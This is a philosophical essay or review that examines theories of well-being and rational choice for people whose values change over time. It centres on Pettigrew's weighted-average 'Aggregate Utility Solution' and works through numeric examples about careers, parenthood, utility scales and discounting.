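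The same difficulty affects one of the decisions Moreno uses to show that her two questions matter in practice. Someone who can choose when to be with a friend, and wants to give the most comfort, will want to pick the period when the friend is worst off. Moreno thinks the row sums identify that period. But if the friend will be disappointed in ten years and doesn't yet suspect it, they don't need comforting about it now.

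Satisfying a present desire about the past may benefit a person, even if satisfying a desire she has lost does not. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, compares two cases. Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes singing seriously, looks at old photographs and wants to have sung well at university. If she did, this seems good for her at fifty. Gary wants to live in Japan at 21, but he has lost all interest by the time his company sends him there at 30. Living there doesn't seem to benefit him at either age. Choo explains the difference with two principles. A person benefits at a time only if she has the relevant desire then, and only if every condition for the benefit has been met by then. Helen meets both requirements at fifty. Gary never meets both at once, because he loses the desire before he moves to Japan.

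If frustrated attitudes work the same way, Nagel's man scores 10 in his youth, because his dislike of old age doesn't count yet, and 4 (−3 + 7) in old age. Moreno would then be right about the old self's row and wrong about the young self's. Choo admits that not everyone shares both intuitions. Bradley raises a further doubt with the case of a baseball fan who wants the Yankees to win the World Series but is stranded in Antarctica and doesn't know what month it is. The Yankees win in October. It would be odd if the win's benefit to the fan now depended on whether it is September or November. Bradley takes such cases to suggest that enjoyment, rather than getting what she wants, makes someone well off at a time.

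### What attitudes across time add to a life

The column sum is more plausible if it measures what a period contributes to a whole life. Bykvist considers an artist who had everything when she was young but was too depressed to appreciate it. Looking back, she values what she achieved. It is hard to believe that this makes her depressed years any less bad to have lived through. On this reading, Moreno's column sum implies only that those years made a better contribution to her life as a whole.

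Even so, the column omits part of a period's contribution. Moreno says that it gives the difference between two lives that are identical except that one contains an extra period and an extra self, and that a life's row sums and column sums add up to the same total well-being. For Nagel's man, that total is 5 + 4 = 7 + 2 = 9. If he had died at the end of his youth, it would have been 10. Old age therefore lowers the total by 1, although its column sum is 2. The column leaves out the old self's dislike of his youth, which exists only because he lives to be old. The column sum equals the difference only if the added self is neutral about every other period, or its likes and dislikes of them cancel out.

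Bykvist agrees that attitudes across time matter to the value of a life, but he thinks they affect the whole without making any period in it better or worse. Someone who grows up in adversity and finally gets the life she always wanted has a better life for having wanted it. An author who falls into a coma just after finishing her great work has a better life if it is published, though the months in the coma don't go well for her. People also care about the order of events. Bykvist would rather work hard first and be thanked afterwards, and would prefer a relationship that starts badly and ends well to the reverse. A theory that only added up the diagonal would leave out both these attitudes across time and these preferences about order.

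Since the benefit belongs to no single period, Bykvist suggests that it either has no date or belongs to a scattered time, made up of the period when the person has the attitude and the period when its object occurs. Defenders of scattered times compare them to the time of a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays. Choo objects that someone who enjoyed only the first half of a football match didn't enjoy himself at the two halves taken together. Likewise, a person who wanted something only when she was young doesn't want it at the scattered time. Saying that the benefit has no date avoids this problem.

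Velleman also holds that a life's value is more than the sum of its moments, but doubts that satisfied desires explain the difference. He compares two lives in which a woman spends ten years in an unhappy marriage. In one life the marriage then becomes happy, and in the other it ends in divorce and an equally happy second marriage. Velleman thinks the first life is better, even if it is no better from day to day. He would think so even if she had wanted to start again with someone else as strongly as she wanted the first marriage to succeed, but had never acted on that desire. Each life would then fulfil one of her desires and frustrate the other, but only in the first would her efforts have paid off. Bykvist could accommodate this by giving more weight to desires that a person has worked to fulfil.

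He leaves such weights open, but suggests they may depend on how long the person had the attitude, how she came by it, how closely connected her earlier and later selves are, and how valuable the thing she wanted is. Without these weights, the theory can't settle Aneri's choice. Her years as an officer would go as well for her as she finds them at the time, but her earlier objection to living that way could still make her life as a whole worse. For Nagel's man, the diagonal adds up to 17. Counting his attitudes in each period toward the other in full would reduce this to Moreno's figure of 9, and counting them at half strength would give 13.

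## Pettigrew's weighted average of past, present and future selves

Bykvist is asking how well a life goes, so he can leave open how much one self's attitudes to another self's years should count. Aneri needs an answer now because she has to choose a job. Pettigrew proposes that she think of herself as a group of her past, present and possible future selves, with her present self choosing on the group's behalf. She must then decide how to combine the group's judgements.

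Such problems are common. Climate scientists who disagree about sea-level rise may want a single estimate for the whole profession, and a democracy has to turn its citizens' preferences into a government. Someone who can't decide between several moral theories may look for a compromise between their verdicts. Aneri's group is unusual because its membership depends on her choice, so if she takes the conservation job, her police self will never exist.

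### Why not find one set of values to follow?

Nobody would need to combine selves if a person's deepest values never changed. The best candidate for a constant value was getting whatever one endorses at the time, but this ignores Aneri's present values. Pettigrew thinks it also leads to bad decisions about long projects. His character Chinara is deciding whether to write a novel. While writing, she will badly want to have written one but will see little value in a half-finished manuscript. Once she finishes, she will no longer care about having written it. She will never get something at a time when she wants it, so a theory that scores each moment separately implies that she shouldn't start. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational to start, since she would spend every day working towards what she then values most.

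Chinara's case is also awkward for anyone who judges each period only by the self who lives it and then adds up the results. Bykvist can reply that satisfied attitudes across time may improve a whole life without improving any period in it. Pettigrew would welcome a version of the theory in which each self values the whole life instead of its own moment. That version is a special case of his own view in which every self gets equal weight.

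Another approach is to appeal to second-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. Giang values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He is sure that spending time with her would change him. If his choice should follow his second-order preferences, he should see more of Gail, and Pettigrew agrees with this response to the case.

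Pettigrew denies that appealing to second-order preferences works in general. They often change along with a person's other preferences, as they did for the man who became a boring father. Even when they don't, Pettigrew sees no reason to give them priority. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but disbelieves that it is below 30°C has to change one of these opinions, but consistency doesn't determine which. Giang could likewise end his inner conflict by ceasing to wish he were more frivolous. This objection seems to undercut Pettigrew's own verdict on Giang, unless there is some other reason to side with the wish. Strohmaier (2021), reviewing the published book, suggests that readers may think higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages they get.

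### What the selves should combine

Aneri's selves base their preferences between the jobs on an overall evaluation of each job, its expected utility, which depends on their credences and utilities. Pettigrew considers combining the selves' judgements at each of these levels.

Combining people's preference rankings loses too much information about how much they value each option. Suppose one person values two options at 10 and 1, a second values them at 4 and 5, and a third at 7 and 3. The averages are 7 and 3, which favours the first option. Three other people value the same options at 5 and 4, at 1 and 10, and at 6 and 4, so the averages are 4 and 6, which favours the second. In both groups, two people prefer the first option and one prefers the second, so a method that uses only rankings has to give both groups the same answer.

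The economist Kenneth Arrow also proved that no method of combining a group's rankings of three or more options can meet three attractive conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, not letting one member always decide, and ranking any two options based only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew is happy to give up the last condition when only rankings are available, because the position of other options can indicate how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. But he thinks it is better to use the strength of each preference directly.

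Combining evaluations preserves information about how strongly each member prefers an option, and it guarantees that if every member prefers an option, the group does too. Pettigrew argues that this guarantee is sometimes a fault. In his example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to stay at home, which each values at 0, or see a film called *Washington*, which may be a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city.

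| | Credence that it is a biopic | Value of seeing a biopic | Value of seeing a drama | Expected value of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maura | 0.75 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| Noni | 0.25 | −5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both would rather go. But if we average their credences and utilities first, the group would rather stay at home.

This looks like a serious objection to averaging credences and utilities separately, but Pettigrew replies that Maura and Noni agree only superficially. Each wants to go only because she is fairly confident of something the other thinks unlikely. He compares them to two historians in different archives. Each has found one of two documents that together prove a controversial theory, and each doubts that the other has found anything. Both therefore think the theory improbable, yet their combined evidence proves it. He thinks that when people agree for conflicting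 reasons, we should combine the reasons and see what follows.

The reply is convincing in Maura and Noni's case. Whichever film it is, one of them will gain 3 and the other will lose 5. If they shared a credence, whatever it was, their expected values for going would add up to −2, so at least one of them would want to stay at home.

Pettigrew combines the utilities of Aneri's different selves but gives sole authority to her present self's credences, so all the selves can share a single set of credences. His reason is that beliefs share a goal and values don't, which he also gave as a reason against simply deferring to a later self.

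### The formula

Pettigrew calls his view the Aggregate Utility Solution. It tells a person to choose an option with the highest value of V:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s, supposing a) × Σᵢ wₛᵢ × Uₛᵢ(a and s)

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is an option, such as joining the police.
- s is a possible state of the world, which includes what the person values at each time as well as what happens around her.
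- P(s, supposing a) is her present credence that s will come about if she takes the option.
- i is a time in her life, which may be past, present or future.
- Uₛᵢ(a and s) is how strongly the self at time i in state s values taking the option and having things turn out that way.
- wₛᵢ is the weight given to that self. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights within a state add up to 1.

The second sum gives each state a single utility, which is the weighted average of the utilities that the person's past, present and future selves in that state assign to it. The first sum then calculates expected utility in the usual way. If the person's values never change, every self has the same utilities and the formula reduces to the standard one.

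Suppose Aneri's past selves get no weight, her present self gets weight w and her later self gets 1 − w. If she takes the conservation job, both selves value it at 6, so it scores 6 whatever the weights. If she joins the police, her present self values that life at 2 and her later self at 7, so it scores 2w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 5w. This beats the conservation job only if w is below 0.2.

| Weight on the present self | Conservation | Police |
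|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 7 |

The rule gives the same result as present preferences alone if the present self gets all the weight, and the same result as the diagonal view if the present self gets none. The diagonal view favours the police, but equal weights favour conservation. The calculation leaves out the police self's rating of conservation (4), because that self exists only if Aneri joins the police.

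"Equal weights" here means equal weight for each of two selves. If the times in the formula are years, and Aneri would spend thirty of them as a contented officer, equal weight for each year would give the present year a weight of only 1/31. Joining the police would then score higher, at about 6.8 to 6.

The result also depends on her credences. Suppose she is only 90% confident that training would change her values, and otherwise she would go on valuing police work at 2. Then police work scores 0.9 × (7 − 5w) + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5 − 4.5w, and it comes out ahead only if w, the weight on her present self, is below about 0.11. If her confidence were below 80%, police work would not come out ahead under any choice of weights.

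Pettigrew's own numbers for the case are more favourable to police work. In his version, Aneri now values conservation at 5 and police work at 3, and as an officer she would value police work at 10. Police work then scores higher if the weight on her present self is below 5/7. With equal weights, it scores 6.5 and conservation scores 5. But these numbers fit badly with his description of the case, in which police work would suit her later values only "very slightly better" than conservation suits her present ones.

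The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly constrains them. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this limits the theory's practical use. In the published book, Fernando's retired self wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri adds the case of Fernanda, who now wants to spend her pension on portraits but expects to prefer charity once she retires. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values extra weight because they are morally better. The theory permits this, but it equally permits her to do the opposite.

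The rule does exclude some choices. Suppose Aneri had a third offer, which she values at 3 now and would value at 5 after taking it. It would score 5 − 2w, which is below 6 for every weight, so she could not rationally prefer it to conservation. But for her choice between conservation and the police, the formula only gives the weight her later self would need for joining the police to be justified.

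### Why a weighted average?

There are many other ways to combine numbers, such as taking the median or multiplying them and taking a root. Pettigrew's argument for weighted averages starts from the idea that a compromise should be no further from the members' views than necessary, which he calls the principle of minimal mutilation.

Pettigrew gives the example of three friends. Omar values going to the cinema at 3 and playing darts at 6, Pepijn values them at 8 and 9, and Quentin at 6 and 3. It would be perverse to set the group's values at 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts, because 6 and 4 would be closer to what each of them thinks.

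If we plot each friend's values as a point on a graph, the three points form a triangle, and the weighted averages are exactly the points inside it or on its edges. The point for 6 and 1 lies outside. Moving from any outside point straight towards the nearest point of the triangle brings us closer to all three corners, because the whole triangle lies beyond the end of that path. From a point already in the triangle, any move takes us further from at least one corner. The same is true for any number of selves and outcomes. So a compromise can be brought closer to every member at once exactly when it isn't a weighted average.

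The proof uses ordinary straight-line distance, which depends on the squares of the gaps between people's values. Pettigrew defends this measure with five conditions. Four of them, including the condition that items people agree on add nothing to the distance between them, imply that we should add up some increasing function of the gaps. The fifth is about how people rank things. Suppose Ben values four sports at 8, 4, 6 and 2, and Anya values them at 10, 7, 4 and 1. They agree that the first sport is better than the second and the third better than the fourth. If Anya swapped her first two values, or her last two, she would disagree with Ben about one of these pairs. Pettigrew requires that either swap take her further from Ben, and by the same amount, because the differences between the swapped values are the same. Adding up the squared gaps meets this condition, giving 18 before a swap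 and 42 after either one. Adding up the plain gaps doesn't, because it gives 8 before a swap, 10 after swapping the first two values and 12 after swapping the last two.

Because the argument applies to credences as much as to utilities, Pettigrew has to answer objections to averaging credences, even though he doesn't average them across a person's selves. One objection is that averaging can destroy agreement about which events are independent. Suppose one person thinks a coin has a 10% chance of heads on each toss, another thinks 90%, and both treat the tosses as independent. Their average credence in heads is 50% for each toss, but their average credence in two heads is (1% + 81%)/2 = 41%, not the 25% that independence requires. Pettigrew replies that these are the credences of someone who knows that the tosses are independent but not which way the coin is biased. For that person, one head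 is evidence that the coin favours heads, which makes another more likely. So the average credences needn't express a judgement that one toss affects the next.

The argument for averaging is sound if distance is the right test, but it doesn't rule out giving one self all the weight, because a corner of the triangle is still part of it. Pettigrew needs a separate reason to reject those extremes. He says that Aneri would never escape her present values if they alone counted, and that she would hardly have values at all if she would abandon them for any that were easier to satisfy. The argument also assumes a fixed group of selves, but Aneri's group depends on which option she chooses. For the group that would exist if she joined the police, the argument shows only that the score for police work should be between 2 and 7.

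### How finely to describe the outcomes

In Maura and Noni's case, the value the group assigns to the outing depends on how we describe it. If we describe it only as seeing *Washington*, each of them values it at 1, and so does the group. If we distinguish the biopic from the drama, the group values both at −1. The philosopher Matthias Hild showed that when a group averages credences and utilities separately, its preference can switch back and forth as the description becomes more detailed. We can't use a rule whose recommendation depends on how we describe the choice unless something determines which description to use.

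Pettigrew thinks his own rule has this problem, although it uses only the present self's credences. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. He values not adopting at 1 throughout. If he adopts, he will get evidence about her temperament after five years and again after ten, and his values will change as he gets it. The table shows what could happen if the first evidence suggests she is an extrovert. If it suggests she is an introvert, everything is the same but with the two temperaments swapped.

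| | His credence that she is an introvert | Value of being her parent if she is an introvert | Value if she is an extrovert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| After five years | 0.25 | −10 | 6 |
| After ten years, if the evidence swings back | 0.75 | 6 | −10 |
| After ten years, if the evidence settles it | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At five years, he will think there is a one in three chance that the later evidence will swing back and a two in three chance that it will settle the matter. If the outcome is described simply as becoming Sophie's parent, his self at each stage gives it an expected value of 2. After five years, for example, the calculation is 0.25 × −10 + 0.75 × 6 = 2. Adopting is therefore better than not adopting, by 2 to 1.

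Pettigrew then distinguishes the two temperaments and gives the present, five-year and ten-year selves equal weight. If the evidence swings back, the average value of adopting is −2/3 whichever temperament she has. If the evidence settles the matter, the average is 10/3 if she is an extrovert and −8/3 if she is an introvert. He calculates that adopting is now worth 0, less than the 1 for not adopting.

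In this calculation, Pettigrew mistakenly treats the two temperaments as equally likely at the end of every path, including the path on which the evidence has made him certain that Sophie is an extrovert. If his present credences take account of what the evidence would show, the probability that Sophie is an introvert at the end of that path is 0. Adopting is then worth 1/3 × −2/3 + 2/3 × 10/3 = 2, the same as before. More generally, the level of detail makes no difference if each later self has updated the present credences on its evidence, its utilities depend only on that evidence, and the weight on each time is fixed in advance.

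The problem returns if a later self will believe things without good evidence. Suppose Pettigrew knows that as a parent he will become certain that Sophie is an introvert, whatever she is really like, and that he will value having an introverted daughter at 6 and an extroverted one at −10. His later self will then value being her parent at 6. Averaging this with his present value of 2 gives 4, so he should adopt. But if he instead averages the values for each temperament separately, he gets 4 for an introvert and −4 for an extrovert. He now thinks the two temperaments are equally likely, so adopting is worth 0 and he should not adopt.

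Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, so that further detail changes no self's utilities. If all the selves care only about pleasure and pain, for example, the description can leave out Mozart's height. This gives the right answer for the deluded parent. The figure of 6 in the simpler description reflects his later self's unfounded confidence, whereas the detailed description uses his present credences instead. The solution is well motivated, because Pettigrew wants only the present self's opinions about the facts to count. It is also demanding, because the chooser has to know what every possible later self might care about, including things that have never occurred to her.

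### Choosing without knowing the later utilities

Paul objects that people can't know how much they would value an experience unlike any they have had. This is a problem for Pettigrew's formula, which needs a number for how much each later self values the experience. Pettigrew answers that a person can assign probabilities to the possible values without knowing what the experience is like. Suppose someone thinks that being a parent would be worth −12, 3 or 10 to him, and he learns that 30% of parents value it at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. If he has no other relevant evidence, he can use these percentages as his credences. The expected value of becoming a parent is then 0.3 × −12 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8, which he can compare with the value of remaining childless.

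Paul accepts that a person could form such credences, but she would still call the choice inauthentic, as if he had let "Big Data" decide. Pettigrew replies that consulting other people's values to learn about one's own differs from adopting theirs instead. A man who follows his society's moral norms because he lacks the courage to follow his conscience is adopting other people's values, while the prospective parent is only using other parents as evidence of how he would feel. Pettigrew seems right about the utilities, and under his formula the prospective parent must also decide how much weight to give the parent he would become, which no survey could decide for him.

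The philosopher Sarah Moss has a different objection, which Pettigrew discusses at length. She holds that a degree of confidence can amount to knowledge, and that it can give someone a reason to act only if it does. About 0.7% of people die each year. Someone who is therefore 0.7% confident that a particular 35-year-old man will die this year doesn't have this kind of knowledge, because she can't rule out that the rate is different for men his age. Similarly, a gay man who wants to adopt can't rule out that gay or adoptive parents value parenthood differently from parents in general. Moss thinks he can't ignore such possibilities when the decision is this important.

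Pettigrew agrees that copying a single statistic would be a mistake, but his reason is that the resulting credences would be unjustified, apart from any question of knowledge. Someone who knows that Craig has an identical twin, and can't tell the two apart, isn't even justified in believing that the man in front of her is Craig. The remedy is to take the other possibilities into account. An anxious prospective parent might be 50% confident that 30% of anxious parents value parenthood at −12, the same share as among parents in general, and 50% confident that half of them do. His credence that he would value it at −12 should then be 0.4, which reflects his uncertainty without ruling out either possibility.

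Moss could reply that such credences, even if justified, are not knowledge. Pettigrew thinks requiring knowledge sets the standard too high, because hardly anyone knows all the causes that make rain more or less likely, and people still have to decide whether to take an umbrella. A doctor whose treatment cured 98% of patients in a trial would face the same difficulty, so it isn't limited to transformative choices. Pettigrew also doubts that knowledge is always a better aim than justified credence. Someone deciding about the umbrella might do at least as well with a justified belief that rain is 90% likely as with knowledge that it is at least 50% likely.

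These replies show how a person can act on uncertain utilities, but the calculation still works only if −12, 3 and 10 are on the same scale as his present utilities. Other parents can tell him that they love their children more than anything they had before, but he still has to decide what number such love would get on the scale he now uses for his friends, his work and his free evenings.

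## Comparing selves on one scale and weighting the future ones

Aneri has the same difficulty as the prospective parent. Her grid puts her present self's 6 for conservation and her police self's 7 for police work on the same scale, but so far this is only an assumption.

The usual way of measuring utilities doesn't justify the assumption. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured how strongly a person values something by the risks she would take to get it. We first assign any two numbers, such as 0 and 10, to the outcomes Aneri likes least and most. Then we find a gamble between those outcomes that she thinks exactly as good as the conservation job. If it is a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, the job has a utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If we had started with −100 and 100, the job would have a utility of 20, though nothing about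 Aneri would be different. We could measure her police self's values in the same way, but we would again have to pick two numbers, and we couldn't work out from her attitudes to gambles which pair would put both selves on the same scale.

This freedom is enough to change what Aneri should do. Conservation scores 6 on both of the rules below, but the score for police work depends on how we write down the police self's values:

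| Police self's values for conservation and police work | Police work, with equal weight for the present and police selves | Police work, on the diagonal view |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 8 and 14 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 and 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 |

All three rows describe the same preferences. But doubling the original numbers makes equal weighting favour the police, by 8 to 6, and halving them makes the diagonal view favour conservation, by 6 to 3.5. Treating zero as the point of indifference, as Bykvist does, doesn't prevent this, because doubling and halving leave zero unchanged.

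Both views therefore need a common scale. On the diagonal view, the scale only has to show which self favours her own life more strongly, but Pettigrew's weighted average also depends on the size of the difference. Moreno's sums across a young and an old self need a common scale too. Someone who goes only by her present preferences does not need one, because she uses a single row of the grid.

### Looking for fixed points

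Pettigrew thinks the strength of a desire is a real quantity that can be compared. Stronger desires cause keener hope and worse disappointment, and lead people to take greater risks. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has shut him out of higher education. His willingness to take that risk is good evidence that he values education very highly. But people can value something highly and still be too frightened to take risks for it, so Pettigrew treats attitudes to gambles as a fallible measure of desire, much as a thermometer is of temperature.

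Economists have long struggled to compare the utilities of different people. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising a similar problem for different selves of one person. Briggs argued in 2015 that theories based on preferences have trouble comparing someone's well-being before and after a transformative experience.

Harsanyi's own solution relies on empathy. Suppose Aneri knows two friends, Ben and Camille, well enough to say whether she would rather be Ben in one situation or Camille in another, judging each situation by that friend's values. She could then place every combination of friend and situation on a single scale. If she could do the same for her own selves, she would have the scale she needs. But if Paul is right, people can't imagine being the selves they would become. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons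 of Well-being*, think preferences of this kind make more sense than critics have supposed, but still don't find them a promising basis for comparing people.

Other solutions rely on pairs of outcomes, one for each self, that must have equal utility. Two such pairs are enough to convert one self's utilities into the other's, as long as neither self is indifferent between its own two outcomes. In the same way, we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit if we know only the freezing and boiling points of water on each scale.

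The zero-one rule assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible ways for a life to go. Each new horror becomes the 0 on his scale and raises the utility of other outcomes, so the rule counts lemon ice cream as more valuable to him because he has thought of a worse form of torture. Similar results follow when the rule is applied to a person's different selves. If police work taught Aneri about horrors she had never imagined, the rule would assign a higher utility to every ordinary pleasure, even if she cared about those pleasures no more than before.

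A second suggestion adapts the philosopher Jacob Ross's proposal for comparing moral theories. Theories that disagree about how bad it is to violate various rights may still agree about outcomes in which no rights are violated, and we can use those outcomes to line up the theories' scales. Similarly, Aneri's career might change how much she values conformity but not how much she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream.

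Pettigrew argues that this doesn't work, because utilities belong to whole outcomes, and a complete description of an outcome includes Aneri's job. After training, she will value eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer more than she does now, and eating it as a conservation officer less. Leaving the job out of the description doesn't help, because the value she gives to eating chocolate ice cream is then an average over the jobs she might have while eating it. After training she will be certain which job she has, so that average will change too, even if the ice cream tastes just as good to her.

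Aneri may still value having chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla just as much as she did before, with everything else held constant. If so, the fixed interval solution uses that difference in value as a common unit. This settles how far apart the police self's values for the two jobs are, but not where they lie on the scale. They could be 4 and 7, or 8 and 11. With equal weights, police work scores 4.5 in the first case, which is lower than conservation, and 6.5 in the second, which is higher.

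Fernando's selves need only a common unit. The same retired self will exist whether or not he opts in to the charity scheme, so adding 4 to all of that self's numbers raises both options equally. Aneri's selves also need a common zero, because her police self exists only if she joins the police, and adding 4 to that self's numbers raises only that option. Bykvist's point of indifference could supply the zero if being indifferent to something means the same for every self. Pettigrew denies that we can assume this about different people, since what is unimportant to one may differ in utility from what is unimportant to another.

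### Matching intervals

Pettigrew's own proposal is to compare a change in how much a person values one thing with the gap between how much she values two things at a single time. Suppose Aneri now values a job as a park ranger at 7 and police work at 2. If she judges that training would make her value police work more by exactly that gap, her police self must value it at 2 + 5 = 7. Suppose she also values the conservation job at 6 now, but would value it at only 4 if it came with a long commute. If she judges that training would lower how much she values conservation by as much as the commute would, her police self must value it at 6 − 2 = 4. These two judgements fix the police self's whole scale. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask people for such judgements, because they don't have to know the absolute strength of any desire.

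This method seems to assume what it is supposed to show if the aim is to justify comparing selves at all. To say that police work would rise in value by as much as the gap between two jobs today, Aneri already has to compare the strength of a later desire with that of present ones. The fixed interval solution has the same weakness, because it relies on her judging that a difference has stayed the same. Both methods are more useful to someone who accepts that we can make a few such comparisons and wants to build a complete scale from them.

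Bykvist calls such comparisons controversial, though he notes that some solutions to his problem need them. Still, people seem to make them every day. Someone may say that she minds her commute more than she used to, or that she has never wanted anything as much as she wanted to leave home at 18. Her friends would usually understand her and might even correct her, so it is hard to dismiss these remarks as meaningless, but they are rough. They may be precise enough to show that Aneri would love police work much more than she now likes conservation, if that is true. They are unlikely to distinguish a 7 from a 6, and the diagonal view's case for police work depends on that one-point difference.

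Aneri also has to judge before the change. A serving officer could compare her present desires with the ones she remembers, but Aneri can only ask such officers. If one of them says that her liking for police work grew by as much as she used to prefer ranger work to it, Aneri can use this only if her own preference for ranger work is about as strong as the officer's was, so she again has to compare the desires of different people.

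### Why closer selves might count for more

The scale and the weights have to be settled together, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. On the original numbers, joining the police scores higher than conservation only if the police self gets more than 80% of the weight. If we double the police self's numbers, a third of the weight is enough.

Pettigrew thinks there are hardly any rational requirements on the weights, just as Hume thought there were hardly any on desires. He instead offers considerations that might help people set them, most of them drawn from Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness. Two selves are strongly connected if they share many memories, beliefs, intentions and traits of character. Parfit holds that connectedness often matters more than whether the two selves are the same person. It comes in degrees and usually weakens with time. Next week,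 Aneri will remember most of what happened this week, but in thirty years she will remember little of it.

Parfit used the idea to defend caring less about the further future. Many people would rather have two blocks of chocolate today than three in a month. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates treats this preference as an illusion, like thinking that distant objects are small. The risk of dying before the chocolate arrives explains very little of the preference. For that risk to justify choosing one block today over two in a week, someone who values each extra block equally would have to think she had at least a 50% chance of dying within the week. On Parfit's account, she discounts the later chocolate because she is less closely connected to the self who will eat it. Pettigrew compares this to preferring that a close friend, rather than a stranger, gets to ride her favourite rollercoaster.

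The comparison makes such discounting understandable, but a friend and a stranger both exist now and can speak for themselves, whereas a person's later selves depend on her to look after them. That might be a reason to give them more weight than she is inclined to.

### Can such a chooser be exploited?

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that people who discount in Parfit's way can be led to waste their money. Memories of small events fade within hours or days, while character and important memories last for years. Connectedness therefore falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose someone always gives tomorrow's self 60% of the weight she gives her present self, the self 30 days away 30%, and the self 31 days away 29%. She can choose either two blocks of chocolate in 30 days or three in 31 days.

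| | Two blocks on day 30 | Three blocks on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her today | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 3 × 0.29 = 0.87 |
| Value to her on day 30 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |

Today she would pay a little to exchange the two blocks for the three, and on day 30 she would pay a little to change back. She would then have paid twice for the two blocks she could have had for nothing. She could avoid this by discounting exponentially, which means reducing the weight by the same proportion for each extra day, but there is no reason to expect connectedness to fade so regularly.

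Ahmed argues that discounting by connectedness is irrational, on the assumption that a person should discount her future selves in the same pattern every day. Pettigrew rejects this assumption, because a person may be more closely connected to tomorrow's self on the day her child is born than on an ordinary Tuesday. But he grants that some people's days are much alike, and that these people would be open to exploitation.

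The charge also threatens his own theory. If Aneri always gives her current self the most weight, her decisions will follow different values as she changes. Early in her training, she would pay something for a future with more autonomy at work. Years later, she would pay to give that autonomy up. She could prevent such reversals by giving each self a fixed weight for life, and Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to do this is to weight them all equally. But then her decisions might seem to have little to do with what she cares about. The philosopher Peter Railton discussed a similar worry that utilitarianism seems to alienate people from their own concerns by counting everyone's interests equally. Some people reply that morality is supposed to take us beyond our own point of view, but Pettigrew sees no reason to expect this of a theory of rational choice.

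Pettigrew denies that being open to exploitation makes someone irrational. In his example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals that evening, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. Pettigrew prefers *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon, so he might pay for a *Hamilton* ticket and then pay again to swap it. He would have avoided the second payment if he had preferred *In the Heights* all day. But if he had to make a final choice in the morning, that steady preference would have led him to choose *In the Heights*, the worse evening by his actual morning preference.

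He contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. She would pay £9 for a bet that pays £10 if Andi is under five feet, and would accept £4 for a bet that requires her to pay £10 if Andi is under six feet. If she makes both bets, she loses at least £5 whatever Andi's height. She may never be offered those two bets, but Pettigrew cites mathematical results showing that some consistent set of beliefs would serve her better on average across all the bets she might face, however tall Andi is. That argument treats how much she values winning and losing as fixed. When her values change, there is no single standard for deciding which preferences serve her better.

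The reply succeeds against the general charge of irrationality. Someone who expects to change her mind by the afternoon can also refuse to pay in the morning. But if she foresees such reversals and keeps paying for them, she has made a mistake that all her selves could recognize, and connectedness doesn't excuse it.

### Selling out

Connectedness also includes shared values. Pettigrew has a further reason to give more weight to selves whose values resemble one's present ones, because equal weights can make it too easy to give up one's values. Suppose someone can resist an oppressive government or learn to approve of it. If she resists, her society will improve slightly, and her past, present and future selves will each value the result at 5. If she adapts, her past and present selves will each value the result at 4, and her future self will value it more highly. With equal weights, she should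 adapt if her future self would value the result above 7. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. In less extreme cases, we may accuse someone who adapts too readily of having "sold out".

He therefore suggests that a self should get less weight the further its values are from those of the present self. Only values relevant to the decision should count. It doesn't matter to Aneri's career, for example, if a later self would disagree with her about whether George Eliot should be prime minister. For possible outcomes, he suggests using the same measure of distance he used to defend averaging.

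This gives Aneri a principled reason to put less weight on her police self than on her present one. It also brings Pettigrew's theory closer to the view that only present preferences count, because the more an experience would change a person's values, the less weight her changed values get in deciding whether she should have it. Someone who expects parenthood to alter what she wants only slightly would give substantial weight to the preferences she would have as a parent, while someone who expects it to change nearly everything she wants could almost ignore them.

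### Fernando and Fernanda

Fernando's pension is a simpler test, because he can't affect what he will value when he retires. Suppose he now values giving to charity at 6 and keeping the money at 4, and his retired self will value giving at 3 and keeping at 7. If his present self gets weight w and his retired self gets 1 − w, giving scores 6w + 3(1 − w) and keeping scores 4w + 7(1 − w). Giving scores higher if w is more than two-thirds, in which case he should opt in to the scheme.

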